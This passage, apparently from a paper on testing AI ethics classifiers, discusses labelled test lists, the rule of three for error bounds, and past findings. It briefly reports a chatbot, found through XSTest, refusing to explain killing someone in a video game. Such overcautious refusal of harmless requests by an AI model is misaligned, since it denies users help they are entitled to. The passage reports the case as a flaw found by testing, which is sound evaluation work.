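Testing in this way takes a lot of human work. The second experiment needed 2,688 comparisons to rank eight sets of answers to 12 scenarios, and testing a new model would require more assessors. Once a list of actions has been labelled, a classifier can judge thousands of them in minutes with almost no further human work. The developer can run the same list after every change to the training data or the threshold, and read each action whose verdict has changed.

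A fixed list is also good at catching gross errors that people can recognize without a theory of ethics. XSTest showed that a widely used chatbot would not explain how to kill someone in a video game. The human-rights test showed that Delphi denied rights to poor people far more often than to most other groups. Neither finding depended on a disputed label, and each system's makers then changed it.

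In a test set, the number of clear cases matters more than their subtlety. If a classifier makes no mistakes on n random cases, its true error rate on cases of that kind is below about 3/n, with 95% confidence. A list of 300 obvious wrongs can therefore support a claim of less than 1% error on obvious wrongs. The developer would need 3,000 to support a claim of less than 0.1%, which might be necessary for an agent that takes thousands of actions a day.
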